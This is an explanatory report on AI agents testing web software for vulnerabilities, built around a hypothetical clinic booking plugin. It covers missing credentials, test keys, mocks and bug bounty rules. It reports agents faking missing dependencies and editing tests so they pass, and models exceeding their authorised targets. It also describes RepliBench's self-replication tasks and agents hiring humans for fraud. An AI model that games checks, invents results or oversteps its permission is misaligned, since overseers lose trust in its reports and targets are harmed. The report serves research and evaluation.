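Few researchers mention the problem. One exception is *HerAgent* (2026), a study of agents that set up software, which lists private credentials and paid services among the things its four datasets may not represent. But its chart of failure reasons leaves out records affected by external conditions, so readers can't tell how often a missing credential caused a failure.

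Dropping the same 20 tasks for every model does little harm if the aim is to rank models on the other 80. But a company would be misled if it read a score of 90% as the share of its own vulnerabilities that an agent could confirm. Giving an agent a working mailbox and phone number also wouldn't raise its score, because none of the remaining tasks requires them.

### What a fair report would include

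A fairer report would list every path the agent found but couldn't test, explain why, and include results with and without supplied credentials. For the booking plugin, it would record that the refund attack never ran because there was no payment key. Readers could then distinguish that case from one like Sucuri's SQL injection, where the attack ran and failed.

Sajadi and colleagues already do some of this. When AXE fails to exploit a suspected vulnerability, it summarises what it tried and observed. They recommend that a person still review the suspected vulnerability, and they don't treat the failure as evidence that it isn't real.

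An agent's stated reasons for not testing something need checking too. One of the ReproBench CVEs affected Xiaomi devices whose firmware anyone could download. In 14 of the 15 runs, the agent assumed the firmware was unavailable and wrote a simulation without trying to download it. In the other run, it contacted Xiaomi's server and found the file. If the agents in those 14 runs had explained why they hadn't tested the real device, they would have blamed an environment gap that didn't exist. A report should therefore include the failed request or error message behind each claim that something was missing.

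An experiment by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, shows why results with and without credentials should be reported together. They tested agents on 12 SQL injection vulnerabilities under three conditions. They gave the agent a login token (a string that identifies a user as already logged in), told it to log in by itself, or gave it no help with logging in.

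The best combination of agent and model triggered eight of the 12 vulnerabilities (67%) with the token, six (50%) when it had to log in, and one (8%) with no help. Reporting only the 67% or only the 8% would be accurate, but the two figures would give readers very different ideas of what the agent could do.

The models date from 2025 and the researchers didn't let them use a browser, so the gap may be smaller now. The logins were for applications on the researchers' own machines, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent test with payment keys or SMS codes. The sample was also narrow, because the 12 came from a set of 80 web vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues had cut down from 744, partly by dropping any project larger than 30 megabytes.

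Other kinds of help can change a score just as much. On CVE-Bench, AXE succeeded on 30% of the vulnerabilities when it had the source code and the location of the suspected flaw. Earlier systems without either succeeded on 10%. Part of that difference comes from AXE's design, since a simpler agent with the same information reached 17.5%.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for evaluating agents in more realistic conditions. Experts first list the known vulnerabilities in a complex target. A language model then matches the agent's findings to that list, and duplicate reports count only once. Experts periodically review the unmatched findings and add any real vulnerabilities to the list. The protocol also calls for repeated runs and for figures on time and cost.

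These rules would handle the double refund poorly. If the experts have listed the bug and the agent stops because it has no payment key, the result counts as a miss, just as if the agent had never noticed the refund code. If the experts haven't listed it and the agent reports it as unproven, it may count as a false positive until somebody reviews it, and the reviewer would also need a payment key. The protocol's rules on scoring, repetition and cost don't require a list of untested paths or a comparison of results with and without credentials.

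Repeated runs could also give a false impression of thoroughness. Conde and colleagues recommend pooling findings from several runs, because an agent may explore different parts of the target each time. They also suggest that evaluators could shorten the runs if most discoveries come early. But every run without a payment key stops at the same point in the refund code, so even when the agent stops finding new vulnerabilities, there may be more in the code it couldn't reach.

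Evaluators could fix much of this without redesigning the protocol. Each entry on the experts' list can already note whether testing the vulnerability requires a key, an account or a phone. Evaluators could then run the agent with and without those items and compare the results using the statistical tests that Conde and colleagues recommend for comparing two versions of an agent.

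## Can test keys, test accounts and simulated services fill the gap?

Test keys, test accounts and simulated services can fill the gap for most of the booking plugin, as long as somebody with an account sets them up. The clinic could lend its own access, or the agent could use the test mode that many providers offer to developers. If neither is available, the agent can write a mock of the outside service. A mock is the easiest substitute to get but the least reliable, because the agent decides how it behaves.

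### What owners hand over

The security company Intruder sells penetration tests in which AI agents attack a customer's web application with permission. Haigh explains in *AI Penetration Testing* that customers must supply source code but can choose whether to supply test accounts. Without accounts, Intruder's agent, like AWS's, can test only public pages. Intruder recommends accounts at every access level, and accounts from different client organisations if several share the application, so that the agent can check whether one user can reach another's data. Intruder uses about a dozen accounts to test its own platform.

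Customers can also enter API keys and the secrets behind authenticator apps. Haigh doesn't describe a way to pass on an SMS code, so the clinic's login might still be a problem.

Intruder advises customers to point the agent at a staging copy of their site, a private duplicate for testing, rather than the live site. To prove that an attack works, the agent may delete data, send notifications or set off actions in connected services. A staging copy shouldn't charge real cards, so its payment key will probably be a test key.

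When an agent can't log in with an account it was lent, it may misidentify the cause. Many login pages have a CAPTCHA, a test that the visitor is human, which runs before the site checks the password. An agent that fails the CAPTCHA may therefore report that the password is wrong, even though the site never checked it. CAPTCHA providers offer dummy keys that make the test always pass, but the site's operator has to replace one key in the web page and another on the server. If they replace only the one in the web page, the server rejects every login.

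A login can also expire halfway through a test. Jha (2026), in *How Agentic Pentesting Separates Test Failures From Real Security Findings*, describes a tool that loses its session, carries on as a logged-out visitor and records the payment pages as tested. Logging back in as an administrator instead of an ordinary user would spoil every later test of who can see what. Jha writes for a company that sells agentic pentesting and gives no figures for how often this happens, but it seems sensible for the tool to report a path as "not vulnerable" only if the attack ran to the end and did no harm.

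The small SQL injection experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to be the only measured comparison of agents with and without logins, and in it a login token helped a great deal. Across all 80 vulnerabilities they tested, the best combination of agent and model wrote attack scripts that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the vulnerability in only 21%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to logins and complicated setups.

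### Payments that move no money

A new Stripe account starts in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with its own API keys. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, no bank or card network takes part, and requests return simulated payments, customers and refunds. To make a test payment, a tester enters the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242 with any future expiry date and any three-digit security code.

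With a test key in the plugin's settings, the agent could book an appointment, pay, cancel and ask for a second refund. Stripe's own servers would answer, so the agent wouldn't have to guess how they treat the request. The agent needs an internet connection, which rules out a sealed lab like Sucuri's. A clinic that hires a tester can invite them into a sandbox without exposing live data, according to Stripe's *Test your integration*. Stripe's customer agreement forbids testing on the live service with real card details, according to Stripe's *Testing*, so a tester may not use a real card there to get around the sandbox's limits.

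The choice of test card can determine whether a test covers delayed or failed refunds. On Stripe's live service, a refund can stay pending before it succeeds, or appear to succeed and fail later. With most test cards, Stripe completes the refund immediately and its status never changes.

Suppose the clinic refunds half of a $60 fee after a late cancellation, and the plugin marks a booking as refunded only when the provider reports that the refund succeeded. On the live site, a patient might cancel again while the first $30 refund is pending and collect another $30. An agent paying with the 4242 test card would probably miss this bug, because the first refund would finish before the agent could cancel again. Stripe has one test card whose refunds start as pending and another whose refunds succeed and later fail, but the agent has to know to use them.

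Fraud checks are harder to test. Stripe's fraud system, Radar, normally estimates how risky a payment is. In a sandbox, the card number sets the risk level, so a tester can see how the clinic's rules and the plugin handle a risky payment, but not whether Radar would notice a thief trying one stolen card after another on the clinic's booking form.

### Phone numbers that receive no messages

Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, lets a developer test SMS logins by registering up to ten fictional phone numbers and choosing a fixed six-digit code for each. When someone logs in with one of these numbers, Firebase accepts the chosen code without sending a message. That user has the same access as one with a real phone. Google Cloud's *Registering test phone numbers* describes the same arrangement for sites that ask for an SMS code after a password.

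If the clinic's messaging company offered this, the agent could test the suspected login flaw without a phone. It would register a number for each of two patients, start logging in as the first and enter the second patient's code. A successful login would confirm the flaw.

Other attacks on the login would give misleading results. The developer chose the codes, so the agent can't test whether real ones are predictable. Firebase also limits repeated tests on real numbers but not on fictional ones, so an agent that requested hundreds of codes for a fictional number might wrongly report that the live service has no limit. Test numbers open working accounts, so a number and code left active on the live site could let a stranger in. Google therefore tells developers to store test numbers securely and change them regularly.

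Twilio, a large messaging company, simulates less. As Twilio's *Test credentials* explains, it checks a test request to send an SMS as it would a live one, but sends nothing and never reports whether the message arrived. Twilio's *Why aren't my test credentials working?* adds that the returned message ID is fake and doesn't appear in the logs. Test credentials work only for sending messages, making calls, and buying or looking up phone numbers, so they wouldn't help with the clinic's plugin, which relies on the messaging company to generate and check the codes. Twilio no longer lets customers create test credentials in its new console and directs them to a trial account.

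| Step | What happens in test mode | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Stripe returns a simulated payment | Banks and card networks |
| Fraud check | The card number sets the risk level | Radar's own assessment of the payment |
| Refund | It usually succeeds immediately | Delays and later failures, unless the tester uses a special card |
| Dispute with the cardholder's bank | A card number starts the dispute, and a fixed phrase wins or loses it | Anyone weighing real evidence |
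| Receipt | Stripe doesn't email customers by default | Delivery of the email |
| SMS login | Firebase accepts a code the developer chose | Random codes, delivery and limits on repeated requests |
| Sending an SMS | Twilio checks the request and returns a fake message ID | Delivery, and the report that confirms it |

### How a mock gets the refund wrong

Without an account, the agent could write a small program that answers the plugin's requests in the payment provider's place. The plugin would send its refund request to that program, and the test would run to the end. But the result could be misleading if the agent's assumptions about the provider were wrong.

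Suppose the real provider never pays back more than the original charge. A patient who pays $60 gets all of it back for cancelling early and $30 for cancelling late. The plugin doesn't check whether it has already refunded a booking, so the patient cancels twice.

| Who answers the refund request | Two early cancellations | Two late cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| The real provider | Pays $60, then refuses | Pays $30 twice, a real vulnerability |
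| A mock that accepts every refund | Pays $60 twice, an invented loss | Pays $30 twice, which is correct |
| A mock that allows one refund per payment | Pays $60, then refuses, which is correct | Pays $30 once, hiding the vulnerability |

The mock that accepts everything makes the early cancellation look like a way to steal $60. The stricter mock, though it seems more careful, would lead the agent to drop a flaw that costs the clinic $30 each time. Both return responses in the right format, so a reader couldn't tell from the test log which mock to trust.

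An agent could fix this mock by adding the provider's limit if it found the limit in the documentation, but documentation may not cover every detail. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI office assistants, built mocks of five services, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack, and compared them with requests and responses recorded from real accounts. In the process, it fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services.

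That method would suit the clinic's calendar, but it requires a real account, which the agent doesn't have. Without recordings, a model can only write responses that seem plausible. *MIRAGE* (2026) criticises existing tools that have a language model fill in a service's responses, because the data looks right but nobody has checked it against the real service's behaviour.

### Agents that invent what they can't get

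Agents often write a substitute without being asked. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents add mocks to software tests more often than other contributors do. In the ReproBench runs, the agents' most common failure was imitating the vulnerable software.

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) at Uppsala University built software projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company's private server. Matter then asked agents to set up the projects so that their tests passed. Since an honest setup was impossible, a pass meant that the agent had faked the package or changed the tests.

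When no rule banned homemade replacements, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each cheated in all 16 of their runs. Giving them a tool for reporting problems made no difference, because neither model used it. Cheating stopped when the instructions banned homemade replacements, the agent had the reporting tool, and the run ended as soon as the agent filed a report. The agents also succeeded in every run on a control project that could be set up without cheating, so the rule didn't make them give up too easily.

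The rule alone was less dependable. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3.5-Plus on an existing setup system, the agent still cheated in 15 of 24 runs after being told not to. One agent quoted the rule, then decided it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires." The full remedy also failed on another system, Repo2Run, until Matter replaced that system's original prompt, which had put more pressure on the agent to pass the tests.

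In a case similar to the booking plugin, Matter took a real project and added a check that compared a webhook's signature with one made from a secret key, but withheld the key from the agent. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it and then invented one. It also changed the signature that the test expected so that its own key would pass.

These experiments are small, and the agents were setting up software, not looking for vulnerabilities. Still, they suggest that an agent without a payment key will often invent a payment provider unless its instructions forbid it and give it an acceptable way to stop. A mock provider can help in planning an attack, as long as the report says that the agent wrote it.

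### Secrets that only a real attack could reach

At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at the security company XBOW, presented a way to catch false results. The agent has to produce evidence, which ordinary code then checks without using a model.

Because vulnerabilities are rare, a model that is usually right about them can still produce mostly false positives. Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 9,999 who are healthy, so only about 1% of positive results are correct.

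His most reliable check uses a canary, a long random string planted where no attacker should be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in, because it can't guess the string or find it by accident on its own computer. One agent without this safeguard mistyped a command, read the password file on its own machine and took it for the server's.

Where the tester plants the string depends on the suspected vulnerability. The tester puts it in a file on the server to check whether an attacker can read files or run code, and in the database to check for SQL injection. To check whether an attacker can make the site fetch pages that outsiders can't reach, the tester puts it on an internal web server. All three require the cooperation of whoever controls the server. With free software like the booking plugin, testers can run their own copy and plant the string themselves.

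To test for flaws in who can see what, someone plants the string inside the application by hand. A tester with two patient accounts could put one in the second patient's private notes and give the agent only the first patient's login. If the agent returned the string, that would prove that one patient can read another's records. Dolan-Gavitt's team used strings planted by hand to find a way past the access rules of Redmine, a project-management program.

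Too much access can ruin this check. When the team tested software that still had its default passwords, agents collected many of the strings by logging in as the administrator. A customer who lends an agent an administrator account has the same problem with any string that administrators are allowed to read.

Some checks need no help from the owner. A program can confirm that an attacker can plant a script in a page by opening the agent's link in a browser and watching for a pop-up from the website being tested. For a suspected SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests that should make the database pause, one for one second and the other for five, and a program sends both and times the responses. These checks suit outside researchers, but they are easier to fool. One agent submitted a link that was itself a script, which produced the pop-up without involving the website.

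The team used both kinds of check on software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more waiting. Of those reported, 46% were flaws that let a link run an attacker's script on a page, which a program can confirm without the owner's help.

XBOW has since extended the approach to flaws that are harder to check, such as one that lets a patient open someone else's booking by changing the number in a web address. In *AI for Pentesting*, Ziegler (2026) describes how XBOW's system confirms such a flaw in small steps, checking first that the page exists, then that the agent can open a record there, and then that the record is closed to logged-out visitors. Ziegler gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how well this works.

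A planted string can't confirm the double refund, because the patient gets money without seeing any secret. With a test key, an ordinary program could add up the refunds in the payment provider's sandbox and compare the total with the original charge. That would catch a patient who got back $120 after paying $60, but it would miss two late refunds of $30, which add up to the $60 paid, unless somebody told the program that the clinic meant to keep half.

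## Can agents obtain accounts, payment and phone numbers for themselves?

Someone has to sign up to get a test key or test account. If agents could sign up themselves, an outside researcher could test the clinic's booking plugin without waiting for the clinic or the plugin's maker to lend access.

By late 2026, agents can do some of this. They can work through long online forms, pay by card once a person has approved the purchase, and open an account with at least one large internet company on a user's behalf. They make these payments and open these accounts in the name of a person who has already signed up somewhere. Many of the websites a tester might want to attack also forbid or discourage automated testing, so an agent that could get access might still not be allowed to test them.

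### Working the screen

Sign-up forms and page builders are both designed for a person using a mouse. In May 2026, Yu expected agents to be able to handle page builders such as Elementor within months. Scores on OSWorld, a family of benchmarks in which an agent operates a desktop computer, give some indication of whether he was right.

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each. By August 2026, the best system had completed 90.2% of a checked version of them, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 had completed 86.0% using only the graphical interface. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading receipts, tracing the orders through an email inbox and a bank's website, and adjusting when a new email changes the task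 halfway through.

The long tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but it earns a partial score for those it passes.

| Benchmark | When | Best system | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (short tasks) | August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Not used |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
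| OSWorld 2.0, with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | By December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 89.3% |

The third row comes from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a page that collects published results and warns against comparing them too closely. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%.

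Some of the rise comes from changes to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on version 2.0's offline tasks, about seven points less than on version 2.1's. The offline tasks may also be slightly easier than the full set, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three points more on them. Subtracting ten points for both effects leaves a gain of roughly 25 points in half a year, which is still very fast.

The completion rates matter more to a security tester, because an attack that fails at one step usually proves nothing. If Fable 5.1 had missed checkpoints at random, passing 78% of them would have given it about a 0.1% chance of passing all 27. It completed 41.7% of the tasks, so its mistakes must be concentrated in some of them. An agent might therefore work well in one page builder and get stuck in another.

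Yu's forecast looks right, though the evidence is indirect. None of these scores is for Elementor, but the long tasks include work in video and music editors, where users also arrange things on a screen by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can install and test software by itself and check that a website's features work, which is close to what testing a page builder involves. Even in June, *OSWorld 2.0* found that the best agents rarely failed at clicking and dragging. More often they forgot an instruction, missed a message that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

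The scores are much weaker evidence that agents can sign up for a real service, because no outside company had to decide whether to accept the agent as a customer. The benchmark uses self-hosted copies of 31 websites, partly because real sites change their layout and block bots. When a task needs information or authorisation that only the user can give, a language model plays the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested a way of organising agents for long jobs, used the same Qwen model to do the work, answer as the user and help mark the result.

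### Paying with somebody's approval

Link is Stripe's service for storing a shopper's payment details. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced a version that an agent can use without holding the owner's card.

According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent must first file a spending request with an amount and an explanation. To get a card number, it must also give the seller's name and web address. The owner receives a notification and reviews the request. If the owner approves, Link gives the agent either a single-use card number or a payment token, and can restrict it to a particular amount, currency and seller.

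For now, the owner has to review every request, but Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may pay without asking. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill*, a set of instructions for using Link with the Hermes agent, says that Hermes can't approve its own spending and that the service is open only to people in the United States. According to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, an agent can also read the balances and transactions of accounts the customer chooses to share.

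A wallet like this could remove some of the obstacles that stopped agents in earlier experiments. The Arizona State agent that asked for a Bluetooth sniffer could have ordered one once a researcher approved the purchase. CVE-Factory built some of its mocks because the real software was behind a paywall, and an agent with a wallet could have asked to buy it.

A Link card wouldn't help with the double refund, because the booking plugin needs a key that lets a business take payments, and the card only lets a shopper make them. An agent could use the card to book a real appointment on the clinic's live site and cancel it twice, but that would break Stripe's rules on testing, take a slot from a patient, and might lose the clinic money.

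### Opening an account on somebody's behalf

Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, announced that agents can create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive an API token. The token does the same job as the payment key in the clinic's plugin, but nobody has to copy it from a settings page or type in a credit card number.

Cloudflare published the announcement on April 30, 2026, three weeks before Help Net Security reported that agents stop when they need a valid account. So at least one provider had begun to remove that obstacle before Yu's description of it appeared. Cloudflare did this by changing its own sign-up process, much as AWS later dealt with emailed login codes.

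The process still needs a person. The developer must already be signed in to Stripe, which designed the system with Cloudflare, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026). Presumably Cloudflare skips some of its usual steps because Stripe already knows the developer. The user must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*, and so takes responsibility for whatever the agent does with the account.

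The arrangement works only with companies that join it. To cover the booking plugin, the payment, calendar and messaging companies would each have to offer something similar. The payment provider could do this more easily for a sandbox than for a live account, which requires checks on a real business.

Personal agents avoid sign-up by using accounts their owner already has. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and OpenAI opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026. A researcher could test the clinic's calendar link through a connected account, preferably one created for the test, because the test fills a calendar with event titles that contain malicious scripts.

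The person running the agent still has to arrange for it to receive SMS codes, because neither a one-time card nor a Cloudflare token comes with a phone number.

| Tool | What the agent gets | What a person must do | Use for the booking plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe's Link wallet | A card number that works once, or a restricted payment token | Approve each purchase | Could buy a paid plugin or equipment, but can't take payments |
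| Cloudflare's sign-up for agents | An account, a domain name and an API token | Have a Stripe login and accept Cloudflare's terms | Could put a test copy of the site online |
| OpenAI's Dots | Use of accounts the owner connects | Connect the accounts | Could supply a calendar account |

### Getting in with nobody behind the agent

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, examined the harder problem of acquiring such things without a verified person's help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running without permission, including getting money and computing power. With ten attempts allowed at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups. The models could start up rented cloud computers but struggled to pass the identity checks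 that financial companies and others run on customers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about what current models can do. The pattern of those failures still fits the tools from Stripe and Cloudflare, where the agent handles the technical steps and a known person supplies the identity.

An agent can also look for a person to hire. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace opened in February 2026 where agents can pay people to do tasks. Of the 303 job postings visible on one day, software had posted 99 (32.7%) through the site's programming interfaces, though a person may have been directing it. Some postings were for ordinary errands and others were for help with fraud or impersonation.

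The study is better evidence of demand than of success. Only 37 of the jobs were marked as completed, and the site's records listed no worker for 35 of those. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 postings as abusive, with one mistake, but the marketplace had no such screening at the time. An honest tester could use a site like this to find someone to handle a device. But paying a stranger to lend an agent their identity would deceive the company that asked for it, whatever the purpose of the test.

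### Why services turn automated customers away

Companies that offer free accounts have long had to deal with people who open them in bulk. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research on merchants who sold Twitter accounts. These merchants had registered 10–20% of the accounts Twitter later flagged as spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months. Requiring a phone number makes bulk registration more expensive, because each new account then needs a number that costs money and that the company can trace.

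A messaging company has an extra reason to be careful because a fraudster with an account could send texts that appear to come from a bank. A payment provider handles other people's money and must by law know which business is receiving it. Both need a customer they can contact, bill or report to the police if something goes wrong.

To the company, an agent run by a security researcher looks much like one run by a spammer, because both fill in the form quickly and have no history. Even RentAHuman.ai, which expects agents as customers, couldn't reliably tell them apart from people. It recorded the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through the programming interfaces.

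Services could let agents identify themselves and vouch for their owners, and Cloudflare's system is a step in that direction. Until more services do this, blocking automated sign-up will also block some honest testers.

### What may a researcher do on a live site?

If the agent gives up on signing up, it could turn to the clinic's real website, where the payment key already works. Whether it is allowed to test there depends largely on what the clinic has agreed to.

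In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar rule. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, meaning testing that aims to find or fix a flaw and takes care to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. These laws are much less of a concern when people attack free software on their own machines, which is one reason researchers like Yu's team work on local copies.

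Many companies give permission for security testing in advance through a bug bounty programme, a public offer to accept, and often pay for, vulnerability reports from researchers who follow its rules. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined 590 programmes on HackerOne, the largest bug bounty platform, to see where an AI agent could work.

| What the programme's rules say about automated testing | Programmes | Share |
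|---|---|---|
| Explicitly allowed, with a limit on speed | 2 | 0.3% |
| Discouraged, or allowed only with caution | 198 | 33.6% |
| Nothing | 259 | 43.9% |
| Banned | 131 | 22.2% |

pwnkit makes an agent for this kind of testing, and it sorted the programmes by searching their rules for words such as "scanner" and "automated". A search like that can misread a sentence, and many of the rules were probably written with older scanners in mind, which flood a site with requests. The exact counts deserve less trust than the general picture, which is that very few programmes invite automated testing and most leave the researcher to guess or to ask.

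Guessing wrong about whether a programme allows automation has become riskier. According to pwnkit, HackerOne reminded researchers in May 2026 that a programme's ban on automation is binding, and introduced penalties for misusing AI: a final warning for the first offence, a year's suspension for the second and a permanent ban for the third. In pwnkit's reading, researchers can't assume that automation is allowed just because a programme's rules don't mention it. (pwnkit dated its audit five days before HackerOne's change, so it must have updated the page later.)

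Only 171 of the programmes (29%) had adopted HackerOne's standard promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Of the 292 programmes that pay, 23 had no usable list of permitted targets in the interface that software reads. Some of these named the targets only in their written rules, so a careful agent that relied on the official list would find nothing it was allowed to test.

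A programme also covers only what its owner controls. The double refund involves both the clinic's booking site and the payment provider's servers, and the clinic could authorise an attack only on the booking site.

### When stopping is the right result

An agent that reaches the clinic's live site may be able to cancel a booking twice and collect two refunds. Without the clinic's permission, it should stop and report that it hasn't tested the flaw. Vulnerability-finding benchmarks would mostly record this as a failure, since they count working attacks. Computer-use benchmarks sometimes make stopping part of the task. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must choose a hotel suite on a booking page and stop before the user enters personal details.

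Agents haven't always stopped at the limits of their permission. OpenAI built a test, based on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, to see whether a model exceeds what it is allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that, with the released product's safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A missing payment key can also make a test impossible to complete honestly. The comparison suggests that training can make agents much less likely to look for another way in, but an agent also has to know where its permission ends, and it may not when the rules are as vague as those on HackerOne.

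Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that designers should build such limits into the agents, for instance by requiring a human's explicit authorisation for harmful operations. They add that this helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents but does not stop a malicious one, who can approve an attack on somebody who never consented.

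### Do the rules mostly burden honest testers?

Many security researchers would recognise the objection that limits on sign-up and testing fall mainly on the people trying to get flaws fixed, because criminals don't follow bounty rules.

Yu told Help Net Security that a determined attacker needs only a credit card to run a hunt like his team's, and that both criminals and legitimate researchers were already doing so at scale. Happe and colleagues describe a ransomware operation in July 2026 as the first documented case of a language model carrying out a whole attack. They expect the technology to favour attackers in the short term, even if it later makes good security testing available to more people.

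Honest testers bear a burden too. According to pwnkit, HackerOne's examples of AI misuse include reports with no proof of concept. pwnkit's own agent therefore drops any finding it couldn't reproduce. It would drop the double refund, so the clinic would never hear about it.

Testers may also have limited access to the best models. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, Anthropic normally passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Security teams can apply for fuller access to several of Anthropic's models, but must first go through a verification programme. Small volunteer projects may not bother to apply, while criminals can avoid these restrictions by using a model whose weights are free to download.

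Governments have run into the same problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its list. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers and large technology companies protested that this obstructed ordinary work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The United States declined to adopt the rule as first written, and the countries later narrowed it to leave room for legitimate security work.

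The objection is a weaker argument for dropping limits on sign-up. Merchants could sell Twitter accounts only because opening them in bulk took effort, so the limits cost spammers money even though they didn't stop them. If every service let any agent sign up, spammers could open accounts for free, and researchers would gain access they can often get in other ways.

The argument is stronger against rules that treat a verified researcher like a stranger. A bounty programme could state clearly whether agents are welcome and at what speed, give test accounts to researchers it knows, and accept a report marked as untested if it explains what the agent lacked. These changes would give criminals little that they don't already have. For the double refund, the tester's best option today is probably to write to the plugin's maker, describe the missing check and ask for sandbox access.

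## Why can code alone not show whether behaviour is intended?

If the plugin's maker grants sandbox access, an agent can run the double refund and check how much was paid out, and hardly anyone would argue that the clinic meant to pay twice. Other behaviour is harder to judge. The plugin might also give a full refund to a patient who cancels an hour after the appointment was due to end. The clinic may want this, because some patients are too ill to cancel in time. Or the developer may have forgotten to check the cancellation time against the appointment time, so that anyone can attend a physiotherapy session and then cancel it for a full refund. The code and the result of every test the agent could run would be the same in both cases.

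### The test oracle problem

Since 1978, software testers have used the term "test oracle" for whatever separates right behaviour from wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a function. It takes a record of what the tester did and how the program responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it isn't. For some tests it may return nothing. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of finding such a function. The survey describes this problem as a bottleneck, because automating the choice of test inputs, which researchers have worked on for decades, is of limited use if a person still has to judge every output.

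The cheapest oracles rely on knowledge that holds for nearly all software. A crash is almost always an error, so a tester can recognise one without knowing what the program is for. CyberGym's automatic marking depends on this. (Even crashes have exceptions, since a program built to find crashes may be working properly when it causes one.)

Barr and colleagues compare the tester's oracle, D, with an imaginary oracle, G, that is always right. D is complete when it accepts all acceptable behaviour, or G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*) for a test *a*. It is sound when everything it accepts is acceptable, or D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*).

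A crash detector is nearly complete, because software that behaves correctly rarely crashes. But it is far from sound, because it accepts the double refund and would accept a page that shows one patient's notes to another. An agent that relied on it would raise few false alarms but miss most flaws in permissions and business rules.

To catch those flaws, the tester needs a rule about this particular clinic. A full written specification would provide it, but most testers in industry don't have one. They can sometimes derive a partial rule from the documentation or an earlier version of the program. They can also check relationships that ought to hold. For example, an appointment should presumably cost the same whether the patient books on a phone or a laptop, so a tester can spot a pricing error without knowing the right price. If none of these methods work, the tester has to ask a person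 who knows the unwritten expectations.

### A method that runs commands

Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, gave an example in a November 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. He said a library may contain a method (a named piece of code that other programs can call) that runs commands on the computer, and that may be what the library is for. The method is a vulnerability only if running commands is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it.

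Three invented programs illustrate this. A backup library has a method called `run_command`, documented in its manual as running whatever text it receives. An image library has a method that shrinks pictures by running a command built from the picture's file name, so a carefully crafted file name can add a second command. A website passes text from its contact form to the backup library's `run_command`.

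In all three cases, text from outside ends up running as a command, and the proofs of concept would look much alike. The backup library has no vulnerability, because it does what its users asked for. The image library has one, because nobody who shrinks a picture expects to run a command. The third program has one too, but the fault lies with the website, not the library it uses.

An agent can learn a lot from these programs' code. A name like `run_command` is a strong hint, and an agent can trace the path from the contact form to the command. It is harder to tell from code whose input is untrusted. WPIDE's developers, for instance, trust a site's administrators to run code on the server. Security teams record such decisions in a threat model, but many small projects have never written one. A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and which users and inputs are trusted.

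### How many requests are too many?

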